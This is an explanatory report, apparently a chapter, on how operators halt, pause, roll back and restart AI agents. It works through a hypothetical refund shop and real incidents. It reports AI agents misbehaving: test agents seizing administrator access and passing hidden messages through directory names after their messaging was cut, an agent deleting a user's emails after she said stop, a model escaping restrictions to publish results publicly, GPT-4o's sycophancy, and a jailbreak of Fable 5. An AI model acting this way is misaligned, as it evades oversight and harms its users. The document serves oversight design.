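Perez describes how other industries have divided the power to stop. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one, because stopping a refinery abruptly can cause the release it was meant to prevent. On modern British trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where it is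 safest to stop.

The more dangerous a stop is, the fewer people should be allowed to order it. Pausing the refund agents for half an hour delays some refunds, while shutting them down halfway through their work leaves orders that someone has to repair by hand. The shop could let any employee pause the agents but allow only a manager to shut them down, much as a ship separates the general alarm from the order to abandon ship.

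Even if everyone is allowed to stop a machine, it's possible that nobody will. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue is little evidence that the campaign worked, but the first case shows how poorly a general permission can work. A rule that lets everyone pause the agents should also give a named person on each shift the duty to do it.

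Even a firm duty to order the stop may not be enough. Perez cites an aviation study which found that pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to climb away and try again. The pilots were trained and had full authority to do so. Presumably most expected to land safely, and most did. An operator whose last ten alerts ended without harm will be tempted to expect the same of the eleventh.

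Letting many people order a stop also invites misuse. Greater Anglia, a British train company, recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. With agents, the order may come from someone who isn't an employee. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. The pause command should therefore go through a channel that checks who is using it, and it should only pause the agent, so that a stranger who gets through can delay the shop by half an hour but can't delete its files.

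### Proof of danger or proof of safety

When the on-call staff said on 27 June that stopping was "not required", they were in effect asking for proof of danger before they would stop the evaluation. The opposite rule is to stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

London's Metropolitan Railway used a rule of this second kind in 1898. Guards protected a stranded train by clipping small explosive charges to the track behind it. A driver who heard one go off had to stop and then proceed with caution. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal, not as a sign that the line was clear. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for serious alerts also puts the burden of proof on showing that it is safe to continue.

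Which rule is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that stopping now would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

Suppose pausing the refund agents for half an hour costs the shop £300 in overtime and complaints, and a real fault would cost £15,000 in the same time. The shop should pause whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 300 ÷ 15,000, or 2%, even if the alert is probably false. A manager who waits to be 90% sure is acting as though the pause cost £13,500.

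For a refinery, *C* includes the chance that the shutdown itself causes an accident, so the threshold is much higher, and it can be right to ask for good evidence first. The same goes for agents that assign ambulances, unless someone can take over their work.

The formula doesn't account for how false alarms affect the people who receive them. In 2014, four workers died in a chemical release at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The control room had received several high-pressure alarms, but the staff attributed them to a common, long-standing condensation problem. If 49 alerts in 50 are false, the refund shop's staff will soon start dismissing them too. This is a good reason to make the alerts more accurate, and to make a pause so quick and routine that nobody feels foolish for ordering one. Waiting for proof wouldn't help, because the staff would receive just as many false alarms and act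 on even fewer of the real ones.

Requiring proof of safety can have serious drawbacks if the proof is slow to arrive. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs that each aircraft needed before flying again. Twenty months may be reasonable for an airliner, but if the shop had to wait even a week after every unexplained refund, its staff would avoid reporting them.

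A workable compromise is to require very little evidence for a pause and much more for a restart. Neither of OpenAI's two early decisions met this standard. On 27 June the evaluation kept running, although responders had found its agents moving through the network by an unintended route. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, two days after discovering the administrator-level takeover and before the people in charge understood what the agents were doing.

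### A duty list for an agent operator

The refund shop's version of a muster list could fit on one page:

| Duty | Who | Next in line | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all refund agents | The shift leader must; anyone on shift may | Deputy shift leader | One refund that nobody can explain |
| Shut the agents down | Duty manager | Head of payments, if there is no decision after ten minutes | A confirmed fault, or no explanation by then |
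| Count the agents and check that each has stopped | On-call engineer | Second engineer | The pause order |
| Ask the payment company to hold refunds | Payments clerk | Second payments clerk | The pause order |
| Record who did what, and when | Customer service clerk | Any free colleague | The first alert |
| Approve a restart | Operations director | Finance director | A written explanation of the fault, and a test showing that it has gone |

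The head of payments takes over if the duty manager is ill. Under the ten-minute rule, the head of payments also takes over if the duty manager is at the desk but still hesitating, a problem that a ship's list of substitutes doesn't solve. The shop has to tell both of them this in advance, or the head of payments will hesitate too. The person who approves the restart should not be the one who installed the faulty version.

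Everyone on the list needs the passwords and permissions that their duty requires. A manager who may order a shutdown at 3 a.m. but has to wake an engineer to carry it out does not have the full authority that the list is meant to give. Telephone numbers also need checking, including those of the payment company and the model's developer. When the Costa Concordia was sinking, its emergency contact reached the wrong manager.

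The wording of the orders matters too. Italian was the Costa Concordia's working language, but the crew came from 38 countries, and one senior engineer later said he did not fully understand orders given in Italian during emergencies. In the shop, "stop the AI" might send one engineer to pause the agents and another to restore last week's database. The list should give each action a single name, and the staff should use those names in drills.

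A small operator will struggle to give each person only one duty. If three people are working on a Sunday night, the list has to show which duties they take first. For the refund shop, these are probably the pause and the call to the payment company, since the money can become unrecoverable within half an hour and the record can wait.

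## Stopping the running agents and accounting for all of them

When the refund shop's manager ordered a halt, agents kept issuing refunds for another six minutes. The order had to reach 200 running programs, and each had to finish or drop what it was doing. Someone then had to check that every program had stopped, which required knowing how many had been running.

### Where a stop can act

An operator can stop a single request (one refund), a session (all the work on one customer's complaint), one agent, everything under one customer's account, or the whole fleet. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, offers the first four, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A company that runs agents for many customers may need to stop the whole fleet, and a model's developer can go further and withdraw the model.

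A narrow stop interrupts less business, but someone has to know which agent is at fault. If one agent has misread one letter, ending that session is enough. The shop's fault came with a new model version, so all 200 agents had it, and stopping them one by one as complaints arrived would have left most of them paying out. When the cause is unknown, it's safer to stop agents widely first and release the unaffected ones later.

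These levels often have separate controls. In ServiceNow's business-process software, administrators go to different places to cancel their own session, end background jobs, and cancel agents' in-progress plans, according to instructions on the company's site. Someone who clears only one of the three may leave work running in the others.

### How each kind of stop works

| Means | How the command spreads | Usual delay | What may keep running |
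|---|---|---|---|
| Flag that the program checks before each action | The operator pushes it to every running copy | Milliseconds to seconds | The action under way, and any code that skips the check |
| Central configuration switch | Each copy fetches the setting at intervals | Seconds to a few minutes | Long jobs that read the setting before it changed |
| Revoked credentials | The issuer notifies the systems that accept them | Seconds, or until the credential expires | Work that another system has already accepted |
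| Blocked network access | A gateway refuses the agent's traffic | Seconds | Local work, and traffic by other routes |
| Ended processes | A tool kills the program on each machine | Seconds | Tasks on other machines, and programs that restart automatically |
| Powered-down machines | An engineer or cloud provider switches them off | Minutes, once somebody has found them | Everything on other machines |

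The first two delays are based on tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a practitioner's blog post, and the others are rough estimates.

Most teams have the configuration switch, which is slower than it looks. In the blog's typical setup, a change takes about three minutes to take effect in the worst case, and about half that on average. It reaches the central service in about 0.2 seconds and its regional copies in 1 to 3 seconds. A cache may then serve the old setting for another 60 seconds, each copy of the program may check the cache only once every 60 seconds, and a web page that talks to the program may add 60 more. The invented company's 400 agents, which together send 800 messages a minute, would send 2,400 in three minutes. Each delay is a sensible default for ordinary settings, but nobody deliberately set the combined delay. tianpan.co recommends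 writing the expected delay next to the instruction in the emergency procedure, so that staff know when to give up on one switch and try the next.

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves it running but takes away its permission to do anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual kill switch, points out that revocation doesn't wholly depend on the agent's cooperation, since it invalidates every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents (agents that the first agent started). In practice, it depends on the systems that check the credentials. At Okta, which sells login and identity software, the "kill switch" for an agent consists of three components that an administrator disables by hand. The agent then can't obtain new tokens (temporary digital passes), but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.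 In the software company Elastic's system, revoked tokens stop working "at the next validation" (*Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*), so a system that seldom checks tokens will be slow to refuse them.

A revocation can also get lost while every indicator shows success. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a network with eight gateways between the callers and their tools. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways never received it, so 112 of 225 calls went through and changed real files and database records. The result was the same in all 30 rounds because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways. The experiment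 therefore can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that confirming a revocation was delivered and stored doesn't confirm that the calls have stopped.

Liu and colleagues split a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues it, and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores it; every gateway enforces it; and no further effects occur. Only the last two count as completion. The refund shop's engineer should therefore check the payment company's log for new refunds rather than rely on a green tick beside "stop command sent".

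An operator can also block network access by cutting an agent's connection to its own model. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a policy that refuses a chosen agent's requests at the model proxy, the relay through which agents call the model. Without the model the agent can't choose its next step, though a script it has already launched may keep deleting files. The policy covers only the proxies where the operator has applied it. It also matches agents by their exact identifier, so if the shop's 200 agents share one identifier, the shop can block only all of them or none. Closing one route may not be enough. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that after OpenAI took away its test agents' ability to post messages, they created directories whose names served as messages.

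Ending a process is quick, but many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any process that stops, so an engineer has to disable the supervisor first. Switching off the machines avoids that problem but is hard to do. As Axios notes, powerful AI systems run across many computers, and there is no single plug to pull. Most operators also rent their machines and would have to ask a cloud provider to switch them off. Governments that wanted to shut down AI hardware would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they would need to know where it is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that tracking chip shipments faced no technological hurdles, but that there were not even working prototypes of chips able to report their own location.

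### Stops that need the agent's agreement

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting her emails. She sent it several messages from her phone, including "do not do that", and it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reports that another user told Yue the single word "stop" would have aborted everything. The details come mostly from Yue's own posts, but they show a design problem, because a person in a panic had to find the right word and send it through the same conversation that the agent was already misreading.

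Some products let an agent refuse a request to shut down. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate may agree or "reject with an explanation", according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. That is reasonable for everyday work, where the teammate may be halfway through saving a file, but it would be a bad emergency stop. The user can also stop a teammate directly by pressing a key. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, a common standard for connecting them to one another, have a similar limit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that cancellation under both is a request. An acknowledgement proves only that the other side received the request, and perhaps that it tried to comply.

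This matters even when an agent is only confused, busy or waiting for a slow tool, although some agents may also resist being stopped. The software around the agent can also be at fault. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports tests of the stop controls in six frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build agents, using simple scripted workflows without any AI model. In every framework, at least one ordinary way of running a tool allowed its action to take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In several, the same tool stopped cleanly in one mode but not in another, a detail few operators would think to ask about. The damage is limited to the action in progress, but if 200 agents are each issuing a refund when they are stopped, all 200 refunds could still go through.

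Pauses had a more serious gap. Five of the frameworks let a programmer require human approval before a sensitive action. If an agent planned a refund that needed approval and an email that didn't, and put both in the same step, the framework held the refund but sent the email. If an employee then rejected the refund, the customer would already have been told about it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 later actions did. It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Real models triggered the problem in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that Khan had designed to make it possible, but it did not appear on a more natural set of customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

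Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that must approve each action before it takes effect. It blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the gate, so one forgotten tool with its own route to the internet can bypass it. Still, the gate seems the best primary stop for the refund shop because it is fast, it does not depend on the agent's reasoning, and the shop can test it by trying to get past it.

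### Half-finished work and the safe state

Suppose an agent moves £400 from one account to another by debiting the first and, a second later, crediting the other. If a halt stops the agent within that second, the customer is left £400 short even though the halt worked, because the money has left the first account without reaching the other.

The agent should therefore check the flag before the debit and not again until after the credit, so that it finishes any transfer it has started. This adds a second to the halt and avoids the problem in most cases. A transfer can still be left unfinished if the machine loses power or the second bank doesn't answer, so the program should record what it is about to do, under a unique reference number, before doing it. Whoever cleans up can then find every transfer with a debit but no credit, and the system reaches a safe state when all of them have been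 completed or reversed.

The reference number matters because someone will probably retry the transfer. In two of the frameworks that Khan tested, an agent that resumed after a pause restarted the interrupted step from the beginning and repeated actions it had already completed. If the receiving bank recognises the reference, it ignores the second credit. Otherwise it credits the customer twice, and the customer gets £800.

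The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but, as Perez observes, legal instruments rarely specify what that state is. A general definition would be hard to write because the safe state depends on the action. For a transfer, either both the debit and the credit must go through or neither must. For an agent that controls a furnace, a safe state might mean leaving the pumps on. The operator therefore has to define the safe state in writing for each kind of action, and a halt drill should not count as finished until the system has reached it.

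Actions already in a queue are harder to stop, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel them. Zhu and Wang give an example in which an operator receives a cancellation acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three signs are genuine, but the agent had earlier reserved something with another company and left a message in a queue. Another worker picks up the message and completes the purchase. Timers, scheduled jobs and automatic retries can also remain active after an agent has stopped.

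They put a barrier at the receiving end, where whoever would carry out the action refuses anything that depends on the old authorisation. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through in runs that only cancelled the agent, and in one that retired the authorisation at its source but had no barrier. The action was rejected in the runs that retired the authorisation and also had the barrier. The test suite was small and artificial, though the result is what one would expect. At the refund shop, the barrier is the payments clerk's call to the payment company.

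Other services may also depend on the agents. If the shop's warehouse puts returned goods back on sale only after an agent marks the order as refunded, parcels will soon pile up there when the agents are halted. Such effects can spread widely, as they did in February 2026 when a configuration change at Google accidentally disrupted a safety filter that all Gemini models on its cloud relied on. According to Google (2026), all of those models returned errors for about two hours, both to customers and to products built on the models, including the AI agent that answers Google Cloud's own support questions. An operator planning a halt should list what depends on the agents and who will do the agents' work by hand.

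### Taking a roll call

SOLAS requires passenger ships to count everyone on board before departure. The crew count again at the muster stations, and if the first count was 4,229 and the second is 4,228, someone searches for the missing person. This works because nobody can board at sea and a person can be in only one place.

The number of agents can change while someone is counting them. In the Claude Code feature described above, which is experimental and off by default, an agent can start teammates that the user neither requested nor confirmed. The software keeps a file of the team's members but deletes it when the session ends. The on-screen panel hides the teammates once all of them have been idle for 30 seconds, but they keep running. Anthropic's *Agent view* explains that a separate overview of running sessions doesn't give teammates and sub-agents their own rows. These are sensible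 ways to keep a screen tidy, but an engineer who counts rows during an emergency may miss agents that are still running.

A roll call needs a register that the operator's systems update whenever an agent starts or ends. A workable one would record the following for each agent:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier, and the person responsible | Stopping this agent without stopping its neighbours |
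| Which agent or person started it | Finding its sub-agents |
| Model version | Finding every agent with the same fault |
| Credentials it holds, and when they expire | Revoking them, and knowing the longest it could go on acting |
| Machine, account and provider | Knowing whom to call |
| Queued jobs, timers and reservations | Finding what would outlive it |
| Last sign of activity | Telling an idle agent from a dead one |

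Recording each agent's model version in the register would help find stragglers, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI shut down days after the others. Shared credentials are the biggest threat to the register's accuracy, because 50 agents using one password look like a single agent. The simplest way to keep the register complete is to issue credentials only to agents already listed in it.

Even so, a register lists only the agents that somebody registered, so the operator has to compare it with records made for other purposes. The system that issues credentials records how many are live, and network logs show which identities are calling the model or the payment company. Computing bills are less precise and usually arrive too late for an emergency, but every agent uses computing power that someone pays for. If 200 agents normally cost £60 an hour and the bill comes to £75 an hour, the extra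 could mean another 50 agents or just a day of long complaints, and it's worth an hour of somebody's time to find out which.

Suppose the register lists 200 agents, the past hour's network log shows 180, and 171 appear in both. The nine only in the log need explaining at once. The 29 only in the register are probably idle. Together the two lists contain 209 agents, and a standard method that ecologists use to count fish can estimate how many are on neither. If each list misses agents at random, the total is about 200 × 180 ÷ 171, or between 210 and 211, so one or two agents are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because an agent that someone started outside the normal process is likely both to be absent from the register and to use an unusual network route.

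Some agents run where the operator can't see them. A developer can count the requests from a customer's account, but not the agents behind them, and it may see nothing if the customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines. The target of an intrusion can find it just as hard to tell whose agents are responsible. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. An operator with a good register should be able to tell within minutes whether the agents are its own.

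During an emergency, the first step is to block new agents from starting, because otherwise the count keeps changing. The engineer then halts the agents and goes through the register. Zhu and Wang allow such a check to return stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate, and they don't let a timeout change indeterminate to stopped. An agent that has been silent for ten minutes may be dead or may be waiting for a timer, so silence alone is not enough to mark it as stopped, just as it would not be enough for a ship's officer to tick off a passenger.

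### Google's red button

Operators seldom publish the timing of a real emergency switch-off. Google did so after an outage on 12 June 2025, although it was switching off ordinary software rather than AI agents. Ventrata, a Google customer, reprints Google's full incident report on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The software, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a new quota check, along with a "red button" that could turn the check off. The new code didn't run until 12 June, when a policy update with blank fields triggered it. Google's systems copied the update around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

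| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready |
| 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and the smaller ones are recovering |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The region us-central1, in Iowa, has recovered |

Some of the best engineers in the industry found the cause in ten minutes, which is impressive. The stop then took another 30 minutes, half to prepare a button that already existed and half to roll it out. An operator who had assumed the button would work at once would have missed a 30-minute limit by ten minutes.

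The fault had spread in seconds, but the remedy took a quarter of an hour. Google plans to avoid a repeat partly by rolling out such global updates gradually, so that engineers have time to notice errors. Gradual rollout is good practice for changes in general but bad for emergency stops, which often travel through the same systems. A stop command probably needs its own fast channel that can only turn things off.

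Recovery took longer than the switch-off. In Iowa, the copies of Service Control all restarted at about the same time and overloaded the database they depended on, because nobody had programmed them to wait for random intervals. On its own status page, Google (2025) gives slightly different times and reports that the other regions were back to normal only after two hours. Two hundred refund agents released at the same moment could overload the shop's order database in much the same way.

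The outage also damaged the tools an operator would use to halt agents. It impaired the system that decides what each user and program may do, as ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025* (2025) explains, while machines that customers had already rented kept running. Agents on those machines could have kept sending instructions to a payment company elsewhere while their operator might have been unable to revoke their permissions through Google. Some customers' monitoring also failed, and Google's first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had taken down its status page. SOLAS requires a ship's passenger list to be kept ashore, where rescuers can read it even if the ship has sunk. An operator can likewise keep a copy of the register, and a second way to stop the agents, with a different provider.

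## Withdrawing a model, rolling back a version and restarting

By 09:56 the refund shop has stopped its agents, but customers whose parcels really did arrive broken are still writing in, and a person or a system has to answer them. The shop also has to deal with the wrong refunds before the incident is over.

### Going back to an earlier version

The obvious replacement is last week's version of the model, if it still exists. The shop rents its model from a developer, and developers retire old versions on their own schedules. Once a version is retired, every request to it fails. Whoever installs a new version should find out how long the old one will stay available and send it a test request now and then. If the old version is about to be retired, the shop needs another fallback, such as a different company's model or a few employees who can still process refunds by hand.

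People tend to be late in replacing a retired model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how open-source projects coped when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model they used. An estimated 82% of switches to another model came after the shutdown date, although most retirements came with at least two months' notice. Of the late switches, 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month. Some of these projects were probably not in active use, so the figures exaggerate how long anyone went without a working service. But an emergency withdrawal may come with no notice.

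Next, the shop has to redirect new complaints to the old version. Ideally this means changing one setting, but in 94% of the switches Kim examined, programmers had to edit source code, and in 26% they had to change the model's name in three or more files. That is easy enough when there is no rush, but during an emergency someone may well miss a file.

The old version may also no longer fit the rest of the system. Since the upgrade, staff may have reworded the prompts, added a tool or changed the format of the stored data. Some models reject settings that others accept, so changing the model name alone doesn't always restore service. The simplest precaution is to save the prompts, tool definitions and settings with each model version and restore them together. Stored data needs a separate check, because the old version must be able to read what the new one wrote.

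Different versions of a model make different mistakes, even with identical prompts. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how well passages of text answered search queries, then compared the grades with human ones. Llama 3.1 gave the right grade more often than Llama 3 (36% against 23% on one set of queries, 41% against 24% on another), but on 6.7% of the passages it was wrong where Llama 3 had been right. Rolling back to Llama 3 would correct those grades but lose correct ones on about 22% of the passages. These were small models doing a narrow task, so the percentages are a poor guide to refund errors. Still, a shop that rolls back should expect the faults fixed by the upgrade to return.

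An agent restored to a state saved before a refund may pay the refund again, much as agents in some of the frameworks Khan tested repeated completed actions after a pause. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that the repeated request may differ slightly from the original and so count as a new external request rather than a harmless retry. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that agents in five frameworks of differing design could be unsafe to continue even when restored correctly. The shop would do better to start fresh agents on the old version and have them check the payment log before paying anyone.

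After the switch, someone has to watch for new faults. A program that returns an error is easy to spot, but Kim describes one that hid the error, so its dog-breed identifier always returned "Golden Retriever". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rerunning tests after any change of model, including a few cases chosen to reveal changes in its behaviour. The shop could reasonably start with twenty old complaints whose correct outcomes are known.

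### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
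| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, the fault is clear |
| Late that night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

OpenAI decided to roll back the update about four days after the release began, and the rollback took another day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

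OpenAI had the old version and knew it worked, but the rollback still took a day. The company says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. An operator with a 30-minute limit can't count on a rollback to meet it and will need a halt or a quicker partial remedy. OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was a sensible way to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback. A prompt change is a weak safeguard for agents that move money, however, because it depends on the model following the new instructions.

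It is hard to say when to start timing the halt. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update, so the company released it. If the testers' comments count as the first detectable sign, the halt took longer than five days. The rollback also could not change what people had already done on the model's advice.

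### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from every customer at a few hours' notice. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon reported to the US government on 11 June.

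The next day's events are unusually well timed, thanks to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026):

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:00 | By a company source's account, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
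| 17:21 | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| 21:01 | Willison can still use Fable |
| 21:59 | Willison's requests to Fable start failing |

The directive barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the government treats giving a foreign national access to a model as an export, even if that person is in the country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered a French engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off all users, although the directive did not mention doing so.

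An operator can limit a withdrawal to certain cases only if it has already recorded the information that identifies them. The refund shop, for example, needs to know each customer's country in advance if it might have to stop serving customers in one country.

Access ended 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive arrived and about nine hours after the reported call. Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because Anthropic and the government were still talking, and the technical work may have taken five minutes or four hours. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the aim.

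Willison's measurement is worth copying in drills. A short script sent Fable a greeting about once a minute and recorded the first failure, which shows when access ended to within about a minute, without relying on the company's word. The script tested only one user's access by one route, so a drill would need several, running on different accounts and services.

Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A person could do that, but a program with Fable's name written into it would have stayed broken until somebody edited it. It was ten o'clock on a Friday night, so few people were probably at work to make the change.

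The two sides disagree about much of what led to the order. The accounts below come from Anthropic's posts, Herrera and Nolan, and several Axios articles, including *They screwed us*. Many of the sources are anonymous.

| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people familiar with their thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Was the release approved? | The government explicitly approved Fable | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway |
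| How much warning was there? | The 13:00 call came without details of the threat | Officials had already spent hours that day trying to get the model pulled |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No | At the outset, it said the problem wasn't real and it would do nothing |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It found minor flaws that other public models could also find | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities |
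| Were the safeguards good enough? | Government testers agreed that the old and new ones were extremely strong | Government testers found the first changes inadequate |

It is uncertain even what was demanded. Herrera and Nolan describe a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, whereas Axios' company source describes only an order to remove them. Anyone timing the response would have to choose whether to start from early Friday, 13:00 or 17:21. In a drill, the person who gives the order should write down its exact words and the time, and the person who receives it should repeat them back.

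The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and access through other companies' clouds was to follow. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

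### Undoing what the agents did

Neither a withdrawal nor a rollback reverses anything the agents have already done. Whether the operator can reverse it depends on the action:

- A *reversible* action can be put back exactly as it was, like a change to a database of which the operator kept a snapshot (a saved copy).
- A *compensable* action can't be taken back, but a further action makes up for it at an acceptable cost. If an agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the second charge.
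- An *irreversible* action has no adequate remedy. If an agent reveals a secret, deleting the message doesn't make its readers forget it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale, which adds actions with no effect and actions that are hard to recover from. They say an earlier state can be restored exactly only if the operator has a full record of it and the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

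An OpenAI model broke the last of these conditions during an internal test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it escaped its restrictions and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

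Restoring a snapshot can undo a program's changes, but it can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the original. This erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the program's changes, and it worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The tests were small and artificial, but a busy shop's database changes far more often than a single file does.

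A snapshot also has to exist before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes building this into each tool, so that a tool for deleting databases first saves a copy and a script for restoring it. The copy must be stored somewhere the agent can't delete it. PocketOS's backups lacked this protection because they shared a storage volume with the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

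Suppose the shop's agents issued ten wrong refunds a minute, at £50 each, from 09:04 until 09:56. That makes 520 refunds, or £26,000. If refunds go to the banks in half-hourly batches, the first 260 went at 09:30 and the other 260 will go at 10:00.

| What the agents did | Number | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued refunds still waiting at the payment company | 260 | Reversible until 10:00 | Cancel them |
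| Issued refunds that have reached the banks | 260 | Compensable at best | Ask customers for the money |
| Marked orders as refunded | 520 | Reversible | Correct each order, using the payment log |
| Emailed customers about the refunds | 520 | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Put one customer's address in another's email | 1 | Irreversible | Warn the customer whose address it was |

The staff have four minutes to save £13,000, so the payments clerk should cancel the waiting refunds before anyone starts on the database. A common approach in software, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to the "saga" pattern of 1987, gives each step a compensating action and runs these actions in reverse order. If the shop followed that order strictly, it would start with the emails, because the agents sent those last, and miss the 10:00 deadline.

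If three-quarters of the other 260 customers repay, the shop recovers £9,750 and loses £3,250. Contacting them all, at ten minutes each, takes another 43 hours. *CoAgent* would not class these refunds as compensable, because it treats every payment as irreversible.

People also disagree about which actions they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of how hard it is to undo the actions of 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI's help. Of the 148 ratings the review produced, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class. An operator should therefore test its list of "reversible" actions by reversing some of them.

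### When to start again

Ship rules offer little guidance on restarting, because a crew that has abandoned ship rarely goes back. The operator of a halted AI system nearly always intends to restart it, often the same day. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

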